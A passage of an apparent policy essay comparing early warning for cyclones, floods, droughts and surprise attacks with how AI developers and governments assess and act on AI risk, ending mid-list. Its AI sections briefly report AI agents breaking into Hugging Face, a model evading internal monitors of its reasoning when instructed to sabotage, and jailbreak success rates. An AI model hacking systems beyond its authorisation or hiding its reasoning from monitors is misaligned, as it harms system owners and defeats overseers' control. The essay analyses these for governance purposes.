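Preparation probably explains more of the fall in cyclone deaths around the Bay of Bengal than forecasting does. Forecasters saw the 1970 storm coming, and many people heard the warnings in 1991. The strongest evidence is Nargis, which killed more than 30 times as many people as Sidr, although it struck Myanmar less than six months later, when forecasters had much the same satellites. Haque and colleagues blame poor communication, a passive government and a lack of planning, and found no record of cyclone shelters there. The comparison isn't perfect, because Nargis hit a low, crowded delta where such storms are rare, but forecasting cannot explain the difference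 in deaths.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that no scientific evidence shows the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns, although they believe these have saved millions of lives. That figure looks too high, since they count about 718,000 cyclone deaths in Bangladesh over the 50 years. Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* describes an investigation that found Cuba, Mozambique, Vietnam and others had also cut deaths more than countries with similar risks and incomes. This suggests that growing wealth is not the whole explanation.

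Whether better forecasts or better access to warnings and shelter would save more lives depends on which is weaker. If forecasters catch 90 per cent of dangerous storms, but only 30 per cent of the people at risk hear the warning and can reach shelter, the system protects 27 per cent of them. Catching 99 per cent of storms would raise this to about 30 per cent, while doubling the share of people who hear the warning and can reach shelter would raise it to 54 per cent. Bangladesh was in roughly this position in 1991. Once the shelters and volunteers exist, longer notice becomes more valuable, because moving a million people takes days. Odisha could not have evacuated its coast in 2013 on a few hours' warning, however well it had rehearsed.

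## Remedies that tie warning to action

When a cyclone is forecast in Bangladesh, volunteers go out with megaphones and people go to shelters they already know. Governments and aid agencies have tried to link warnings to action for other dangers too, and each remedy addresses a different fault. Devil's advocates challenge settled beliefs. Warning offices and requirements to reply to warnings keep them from getting lost. Preset triggers leave less room for hesitation once a forecast arrives, and standing readiness limits the harm when no useful warning comes.

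### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. A red team does this as a group, often by planning as the adversary might. After the Agranat Commission reported on the 1973 war, the Israeli army set up a devil's advocate unit, but by 2023 it had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*. Even so, its head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. He wrote twice to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

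The unit did its job, but the army did not change its assessment. Officers may have ignored the unit because it was supposed to disagree, but they also dismissed warnings from V., the non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, who had no such duty. The strength of their belief about Hamas is enough to explain why they dismissed both.

*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how William Colby, then head of the CIA, also proposed a devil's advocate after that war, but nobody created the post or a procedure for it. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside critics, known as Team B, the same evidence on Soviet forces that its own analysts had. Team B reached more alarming conclusions and exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes, so a challenge can also introduce errors.

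A red team had a better reception in 2011, when American officials were deciding whether to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. The team, made up of analysts new to the case, put the chance that he was there at between 40 and 60 per cent, lower than some of the lead analysts' estimates. President Obama heard both views and ordered the raid. People may have listened to the team because it was reviewing one question for a leader who was about to decide.

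### Warning offices and duties to reply

A dedicated warning office gives someone the job of looking for danger while other analysts follow daily events. The United States had a senior intelligence officer for warning from the late 1970s until 2011. On 25 July 1990 Charles Allen, who then held the post, put the chance of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait at about 60 per cent. On 1 August, the day before Iraq invaded, he warned that an attack was imminent. Senior officials had given more weight to Arab leaders' assurances that Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

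Israel never gave such an office much support. Barnea recounts that a commission in 1963 recommended an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, independent of the army, and that the Agranat Commission made the same recommendation in 1974. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, later took the post. He resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and that the agencies would not cooperate, and nobody has held the post since.

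Another remedy is to name the person who must answer a warning and to require a written answer. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply and must give reasons for any refusal. Outsiders can then see when a warning has gone unanswered and examine the reasons for a decision not to act, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody decided.

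But a written answer can take the place of action. After a fire killed six people in Lakanal House, a London tower block, a coroner wrote to the responsible British minister in 2013 asking for clearer fire safety guidance. The minister replied within two months and promised revised guidance by 2016–17. The government had not finished the revision when a fire killed 72 people in another London tower, Grenfell, in June 2017. A duty to reply would have worked better with a duty to report progress and an enforceable deadline.

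### Betts's objections to reform

Betts argued in 1978 that the usual reforms were either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or likely to create new problems while solving old ones. He considered six:

| Reform | Betts's objection |
|---|---|
| Plan for the worst case | Constant preparation is expensive, may provoke the adversary and wears out people's attention |
| Put competing views before the leader | The leader may lack time to weigh them, or may simply pick the most welcome one |
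| Appoint a devil's advocate | Colleagues learn to indulge and ignore someone who dissents as a routine |
| Consolidate the agencies | Closer coordination can remove independent views |
| Reward or punish analysts | Analysts who fear being wrong write vaguer assessments |
| Train people to notice their own biases | The leaders who most need the training have the least time for it, and nobody can work without assumptions |

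He raised a similar objection to more sensitive alarms, which lose some of their benefit because people trust them less.

Later cases support Betts's view of warning offices and devil's advocates, since Allen and the Israeli unit both gave correct warnings that leaders dismissed. The tornado and road-salting studies give only mixed support to his view of alarms.

Ukraine is the best counterexample to Betts's doubts about reform. After the mistaken Iraq estimate, American agencies adopted stricter rules for stating confidence and explaining dissent. In the autumn of 2021 the president believed their warning, and the White House set up a team to plan responses to invasions of different sizes. The reforms may have helped, although the evidence was also unusually good. Betts himself thought reform could reduce failures at the margin, and that governments should prepare for the rest.

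Most of the reforms on his list are meant to improve what a leader believes when deciding. A trigger lets leaders decide before a crisis, so that nobody has to win the argument again during one.

### How a trigger releases aid

A trigger is a threshold, agreed in advance, for taking a specified action or releasing a specified sum of money. Aid agencies use triggers for anticipatory action, which means delivering aid or protection based on a forecast, before the harm occurs. Their approach has three parts: a forecast with a threshold, a plan of action, and money already set aside. Some AI companies have set comparable thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

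*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UN tied action to warning before the 2020 floods on Bangladesh's Jamuna River.

1. Before the flood, the agencies agreed on the thresholds, the plan and the source of money, the UN's emergency fund.
2. On 4 July, forecasts gave more than a 50 per cent chance that the river would soon exceed a flow expected once in five years, for three days running. This "readiness" trigger set the World Food Programme (WFP) phoning poor households to check their names and mobile-money accounts.
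3. On 11 July, the five-day forecast put the water more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This "activation" trigger released the money.
4. From 14 July, WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food, to each of 23,434 households. It arrived an average of seven days before the local flood peak.

In 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the severe flood peaked. The two-stage design gave WFP a week to do the slow work. If the second forecast had not confirmed the threat, the agencies would have lost little more than the cost of the calls.

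### What evaluations of early cash have found

WFP had no time to randomise the payments in 2020. It could pay only through one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on the same lists that had no working bKash account received nothing. Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households chosen for the transfer with 2,235 excluded ones, mainly through telephone surveys 10 to 12 weeks later.

| Outcome | Households without the transfer | Estimated effect of the transfer |
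|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Took some action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | −3 points |
| Went a full day without food during the flood (recalled in December) | 29% | about −18 points |

The effects are mostly modest, but the cash covered only two weeks of food and the floods lasted more than a month. Part of the benefit may have come from information, because people could also take an unexpected payment in July as a sign that a flood was coming. The excluded households had slightly less schooling and may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. Among people with no schooling, the gains in welfare were similar, but the effects on preparation and losses were no longer statistically significant.

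Comparing early cash with no cash could not show whether the same money would have done as much good later. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum early or late. In Nepal, households received $115 either a few days after the flood peak of October 2022 or about six weeks after it. In Bangladesh, households received $41 either two days before the peak of July 2024 or about a month after it.

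Before the late group received its money, the early group scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet and 6.8 per cent lower on a measure of coping strategies such as skipping meals. Its life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and its score for anxiety and depression was 0.10 standard deviations lower. The differences mostly disappeared once the late group received its money.

Early payment therefore spared people some weeks of hardship without leaving them worse off later, but it did not give them a lasting way out of poverty. In Bangladesh, six weeks after being paid, the early group was still eating better than a third group that waited two months for its money. The benefits of early cash had therefore probably not worn off by the second survey.

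The trial did not test the main drawback of acting early, that the forecast may be wrong. Christian and colleagues chose both groups before the flood, whereas ordinary relief agencies can wait to see whose homes are flooded. Suppose that, compared with a dollar given to a flooded household afterwards, a dollar given early does 1.5 times as much good if the household is flooded and half as much if it is poor but escapes the flood. Paying early is then better than waiting if more than 50 per cent of recipients will be flooded. If money sent to households that escaped did no good, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

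Droughts develop more slowly, so aid can be held until the evidence is better and still arrive earlier than usual. In Niger, a satellite-based index estimates whether crops had enough water, and aid starts if the index ends the season 10 per cent below its long-term median. The World Bank expected this to bring help three to five months sooner, according to *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial there in which large early transfers improved welfare before and during the hungry season more than the usual aid did. The advantage did not last, as in Nepal and Bangladesh.

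Evidence from Somalia is weaker because researchers did not assign the cash at random. Niazi, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?*, followed 1,635 households in Baidoa district through a drought. Recipients' crop losses were 7 percentage points lower, and they ate better, but the improvement in diet faded. They were also less likely to move away, and this effect grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. Niazi and colleagues found no significant effect on livestock deaths, while the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2025) reports that single payments protected livestock better than monthly instalments did. An average over both kinds of payment could hide that difference.

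The size of the payment probably also matters. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, a review by two Mercy Corps staff, cites Mongolia, where $236 and veterinary kits helped herders keep animals alive through extreme winters, and Nigeria, where $400 let families strengthen their shelters before a flood. A payment of $41 buys food but not much protection. This comparison is only suggestive, because the hazards also differed. A randomised trial that began in Chad after drought triggers in April and May 2026 should help, because it compares cash alone with cash plus seeds (*Cash, Crops and Climate*).

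### Malawi's drought insurance

A trigger is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. In 2015 Malawi's government paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company. The company used satellite rainfall data and a crop model to estimate how many people a drought had affected. Malawi would receive up to $30 million if the estimate passed 1.39 million people and a response cost of $58.6 million.

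The rains failed, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. In May the government, UN agencies and charities assessed that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated 20,594, so the policy paid nothing. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, adds that the model placed those people in the centre of the country, when the south was worst hit.

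The satellites had measured the rain correctly, but the model wrongly assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Fieldwork showed that many had switched to varieties that take 90 days. Late rain can save a slow-maturing crop after a dry spell, but a fast-maturing crop has less time to recover, and the rainfall of 2015–16 was especially bad for the faster varieties. Correcting the assumption raised the estimate to about 2 million people. African Risk Capacity (2016) announced in November that it would pay $8.1 million under an amended policy, and the money arrived in January 2017.

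Malawi had planned to start distributing food with the insurance money by August 2016, so the payment came at least five months late. It covered about 2 per cent of the response's expected cost of $395 million. Even the maximum payment would have covered less than 8 per cent, so the insurance could not have replaced other aid.

African Risk Capacity maintains that the model was sound and the input data wrong. Reeves thinks the model was also at fault, because it ignored rising food prices and the damage from the previous year's bad harvest. The corrected estimate supports Reeves, since it was still less than a third of the number assessed on the ground. But ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance in general, and Malawi was not typical. In the scheme's first year, Niger, Mauritania and Senegal received $26 million for $8 million in premiums.

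Insurers call a mismatch between an index and the real loss "basis risk". One remedy is a reserve fund that pays when field surveys contradict the model. Malawi's policy had no such fund. Another is to check every season what farmers have planted. Appeals are riskier because they can bring back the delay that a trigger is supposed to prevent. Malawi got its money only because people argued over the result for months, and Germany, one of the scheme's backers, did not want to set a precedent for renegotiation. A second threshold based on a field survey, written into the policy from the start, would have corrected the error without bargaining.

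Malawi did not renew its policy the next year but later rejoined the scheme and received $11.2 million after the 2024 drought, according to AllAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million* (2024).

A list of agreed indicators can fail in the same way in intelligence. Before October 2023, Israeli officers had built a model of the signs that would precede a Hamas raid. An officer consulted it after hearing about the activated SIM cards, but SIM card activation was not its key element, according to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024). A missing item may reassure people who rely on a list more than it should, especially if the adversary can change its methods.

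### Early warning and atrocity prevention

Conflict early warning systems mostly lack triggers. In 2002, governments in the Horn of Africa set up CEWARN, a regional network whose monitors reported incidents such as cattle raids. Its members at first limited it to conflicts among herding communities, so its remit excluded Kenya's election violence of 2007–08, which killed more than 1,000 people. Members of such networks are often the governments that a warning would embarrass.

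The West African bloc ECOWAS, which has its own warning network, sent troops into the Gambia in January 2017 after President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept an election defeat. Jammeh left the country within days. After the 2023 coup in Niger, ECOWAS threatened force but did not use it, and the coup leaders stayed in power. The Gambia is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal, which was willing to provide troops. Niger is vast and its neighbours were divided, which better monitoring would not have changed.

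The UN tried to change its staff's incentives after an internal review found that officials had failed to speak out as tens of thousands of civilians died at the end of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon launched Human Rights up Front in 2013. Under the initiative, staff were to treat serious abuses as everyone's business, and senior officials met regularly to review countries at risk.

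The initiative faced a hard test in Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh from August 2017. A 2019 review for the UN by Gert Rosenthal, a former Guatemalan foreign minister, found that officials had remained split between public pressure and quiet diplomacy, and that nobody had settled the dispute. By then Ban's successor, António Guterres, had folded the initiative into his wider reforms, and it had lost its separate identity. It gave staff permission to warn without specifying what would happen after a warning.

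President Obama's Atrocities Prevention Board, launched in 2012, had officials from across the American government look for countries at risk of atrocities. It could raise a neglected case early, when a few diplomats or a small grant might help. But it had little money of its own, and the largest decisions, such as those on Syria, stayed with the president and his closest advisers. The first Trump administration kept the board under a new name, and a January 2019 law required reports to Congress on atrocity prevention. In 2025 the State Department closed the bureau that had run the board's daily work.

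Obama also set something closer to a trigger in 2012, when he said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line", but he did not commit himself to a particular response. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, he asked Congress to approve air strikes, but it never voted on them. Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. The threat may have helped to produce the deal, but crossing the red line did not automatically bring a response.

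Triggers are harder to use for war than for floods, because an attacker can deliberately stay just below the threshold or deny having crossed it. Governments are also unlikely to agree to send soldiers abroad automatically when a threshold is crossed. They could accept narrower commitments, such as releasing funds for evacuation or holding a Security Council meeting within two days of a siege, so that each warning would at least not have to compete for attention.

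### Relying less on warning

A government can guard against failed warnings by keeping some protection in place all the time. Gat, replying to Barnea, argues that Israel should never let its readiness fall below the level needed to prevent a catastrophe, even after a complete surprise. He does not want a permanent high alert, which he thinks no country could sustain.

Barnea objects that relying on readiness would require a much larger standing army, which would harm the economy and civilian welfare. Israelis have disagreed about this since the state was founded. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, wanted a small regular army and a large reserve, with intelligence giving enough warning to mobilise the reserve. His chief of staff, Yigael Yadin, opposed the cuts this involved.

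The cost-loss rule helps separate measures worth keeping up permanently from those that should wait for an alarm. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was 1 per cent in any month, and full protection cost 1 unit and averted 16 if an attack came. Keeping it up permanently would cost 1 unit a month and avert an average of 0.16. A smaller precaution that averted 6 units in an attack would be worth keeping up permanently if it cost less than 0.06 units a month. It would also help against the one attack in ten that the warning service missed.

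Standing readiness has the same payoff problem as other kinds of prevention. It also depends on a correct estimate of what an attack would look like. A garrison designed for Southern Command's most extreme scenario would have been far too small on 7 October. The army could have used Jericho Wall to plan a stronger one, since stationing a permanent garrison does not require knowing the date of an attack.

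## Who assesses AI risk and who decides what to do about it

Warnings about AI often start inside the companies that build it, whereas intelligence services usually warn a government about somebody else's plans. The first people to see that a new model is dangerous usually work for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and they report to the executives who hope to sell the model. By December 2026, government institutes, independent evaluators and several American states also had a role, but developers still made most of the decisions.

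### From test results to decisions

| Who | What they can examine | What they can do with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own evaluators | The model during training, and internal records | Recommend safeguards or a delay |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR and Irregular | Whatever the developer lets them test | Advise the developer and publish results |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share, sometimes before release | Inform ministers and the public |
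| Company executives | All the company's evidence | Pause training, add safeguards, release the model or withhold it |
| State regulators | Published safety plans and incident reports | Seek fines from companies that break disclosure laws |
| Legislatures | Public reports and testimony | Pass new laws |

Assessing AI risk resembles intelligence work in some ways. Evaluators estimate what a model can do, and executives weigh that against the drawbacks of delay. Like intelligence analysts, evaluators may be tempted to tell decision-makers what they want to hear, and Kent wanted analysts to have a separate organisation for this reason. A developer's evaluators have no such separation, and their findings can delay the product that funds their salaries, so their position is closer to that of the Thiokol engineers before the *Challenger* launch than to that of CIA analysts.

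Executives have one advantage over the leaders whom analysts warn, because an executive can halt a training run, whereas President Roosevelt could not call off the Japanese fleet. But a delay mainly hurts the company, partly by letting rivals gain on it, while a disaster would mainly hurt other people.

The comparison also fails because nobody who receives a warning about AI can act on all of it. In 2021 President Biden could respond to one assessment with arms, sanctions and diplomacy. An AI executive can stop the company's own model but not a competitor's. British ministers receive their institute's assessments but do not decide what an American company releases. The same episode can therefore be a Type B failure for a company that ignored its own test results and a Type A failure for a legislature that never saw them.

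### Frontier safety frameworks as triggers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published statement of which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help;
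- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

This works like the trigger for flood aid in Bangladesh, but leaves much more room for judgement than a forecast water level did. OpenAI runs most of the tests itself and decides what counts as "many" or "well-defended". When a model crosses the threshold, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders must then decide, but the framework largely leaves the outcome up to them.

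OpenAI can also change its framework, which it introduced as "a living document", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The article also describes repeated changes at the head of the team responsible for the framework. The first version covered AI systems' powers of persuasion. The second, published in April 2025, dropped that category and allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Some freedom to revise is useful. Malawi's drought insurance, for example, failed because nobody had corrected an error in its model. But a company that can rewrite its trigger without anyone else's agreement may do so when the trigger becomes inconvenient.

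### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It had already paused some training for two weeks, after other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. METR investigated that break-in. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

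The evidence was somewhat open to dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts asked the model to break into a widely used web browser without hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

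Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. OpenAI could have relied on that result to avoid a "Critical" rating, but did not. This counts in the framework's favour, although customers also learn from the rating how capable the model is.

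The rating required safeguards during development and before release, against both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions on its own. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, tested its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did this work, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first announcement.

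Outsiders can't easily judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI published only a summary of the report its leaders relied on. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made five attempts would have about a 36 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses automated filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

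Another safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised action. The rating led OpenAI to rely more on monitoring while its models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules.

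### The UK institute's report of December 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute published its own evidence on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
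| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports these figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* and adds that the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 78 per cent unlikely, but only on this network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test is good evidence of what the models could do for someone who had removed the safeguards, but it does not measure how hard they are to remove.

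The report confirmed a warning that OpenAI had already acted on. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been available for three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks, and OpenAI had rated both as Critical at launch. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, so the company may have learned the results in time to use them, but the public did not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the report by telling organisations to reassess their defences, which left the work to the possible victims.

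The evaluators had spent five months building the network, and two models defeated it the first time they were tested. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected it to last much longer. Evaluators cannot use a test that the newest models always pass to tell whether the next one is more dangerous, so they must keep building harder tests just to maintain the warning system.

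### Pressure on the people who give the warnings

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error method of finding problems "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

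OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The delay to Astra partly supports the company, because it shows that a safety finding could hold up an important product for several weeks. But the delay does not resolve Robinson's main complaint, because a company can follow its framework at each launch and still leave its evaluators too little time to find the dangers the framework is supposed to catch.

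Earlier promises are a reason to treat the reply with caution. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling highly advanced AI. The team received about 1 or 2 per cent, according to New Yorker reporting summarised by Tech Brew. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year.

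Lawfare argued that such departures are themselves a warning, because people who believe AI could be deadly would give up perhaps their best chance to make it safer only if they had concluded that the company would not let them. It also considered other explanations, including that the staff were not sincere or that the company no longer needed the team. If the most worried evaluators resign, the assessments of those who remain may become more reassuring even though the danger has not changed.

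An employee can also report a danger without resigning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which workers at an AI company fear that a new system threatens national security but do not know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly solves this problem. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if those staff report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how the company is responding.

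The protection is narrow and may not cover an engineer outside the safety teams or a general complaint like Robinson's about pace and culture. Wasil and colleagues also proposed that officials regularly interview developers' employees and place inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. Interviews would be easier for a worried employee than whistleblowing, because the employee would only have to answer a question rather than start a confrontation.

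### What the laws and the White House accord require

| Measure | Reports | Audits | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published framework; serious incidents within 15 days | None | Developers must follow their own frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | None | No set response to a dangerous test result |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Independent audit every year from 2028 | No set response to a dangerous test result |
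| White House accord, September 2026 | None compelled | Outside auditors, voluntarily | Internal safety teams, voluntarily |

The state laws mainly require reports, which can prevent Type A failures by getting information out of the company. California also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The office could therefore learn of a danger before a model goes on sale, but the law does not give it the power to stop the model.

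SB 53 comes closest to compelling action, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is small. These rules apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. Betts worried that punishing intelligence analysts for their mistakes would encourage vagueness in the same way.

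Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company did what it said it would, but their audits will be less useful if the company promised little.

The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. Missing the December deadline would break no law, though a company may care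 about breaking a public promise to the president.

None of the four measures specifies a capability at which a developer must stop training a model or keep it off the market. The developer makes that decision unless a government finds another legal power to intervene.

### Preparing without a forecast

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should not rely on predicting which AI danger will come first. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ widely, and new capabilities can appear abruptly. Even a correct forecast may lead to the wrong preparations. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The country's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more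 than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely.

Developers' frameworks use thresholds, which avoid the need to predict a date. Mengesha and colleagues accept this as an advantage, but they object that people can disagree about where a threshold should be or whether a model has crossed it, and that this disagreement can block action. Developers set different thresholds, outsiders cannot reliably check them, and competition pushes companies to keep going.

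Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out now who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down. They repeat the exercise for varied scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks. A government could then invest first in abilities that help in many scenarios or that are irreplaceable in the worst ones.

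Their pilot shows how the method works but is too small to set priorities. The research team rated only 13 of 65 government abilities, each once or twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under most of the decision rules they tried. But they judged that mobilising institutions could decisively stop a crisis in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for restricting a model's deployment. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities. A government with a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, would have all 12 only 28 per cent of the time.

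The method does not entirely remove the need for probabilities. Giving every scenario equal weight is a judgement about how much each one matters, and a finance minister choosing between AI preparations and flood defences would still want to know how likely each disaster is. But the case for preparing before anyone crosses a threshold is strong. OpenAI's framework specified what the company should do when Astra became dangerous enough, but it could not determine which government agency should act or what powers it would need.

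## What the record suggests about responses to AI warnings

Governments could start preparing for an AI crisis now, but many people who work on AI policy doubt that they will do much before a warning shot. A warning shot is an AI incident or demonstration that falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger danger plain to the public or governments. People disagree about whether one would lead to strong policy, and events since July 2026 offer a first test. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*).

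### Why a warning shot might lead to strong policy

The hopeful view is that catastrophic risk from AI sounds like science fiction to most politicians, but a visible accident would make it credible. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. An accident can make the problem undeniable overnight and may make the politics more favourable.

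The usual example is Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had led to no treaty, because little radiation escaped and the United States could correct the faults through its own rules.

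The ozone layer is another hopeful case. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could damage it, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out. By then the United Nations had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. COVID-19 did far more immediate harm, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. That agreement has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

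Shocks seem to lead to treaties when an expert body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align and a solution is ready. These conditions are drawn from a handful of famous cases, so the same cases cannot be used to test them. AI currently meets few of the conditions, since it has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and its two leading countries, the United States and China, are rivals. The Chernobyl conventions did not limit reactor construction, so they are a better precedent for sharing information about AI accidents than for halting AI development.

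### Why a warning shot might be missed or wasted

Some researchers want to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that a warning shot would have to meet eight conditions to produce an effective response:

- likely: it has to happen at all;
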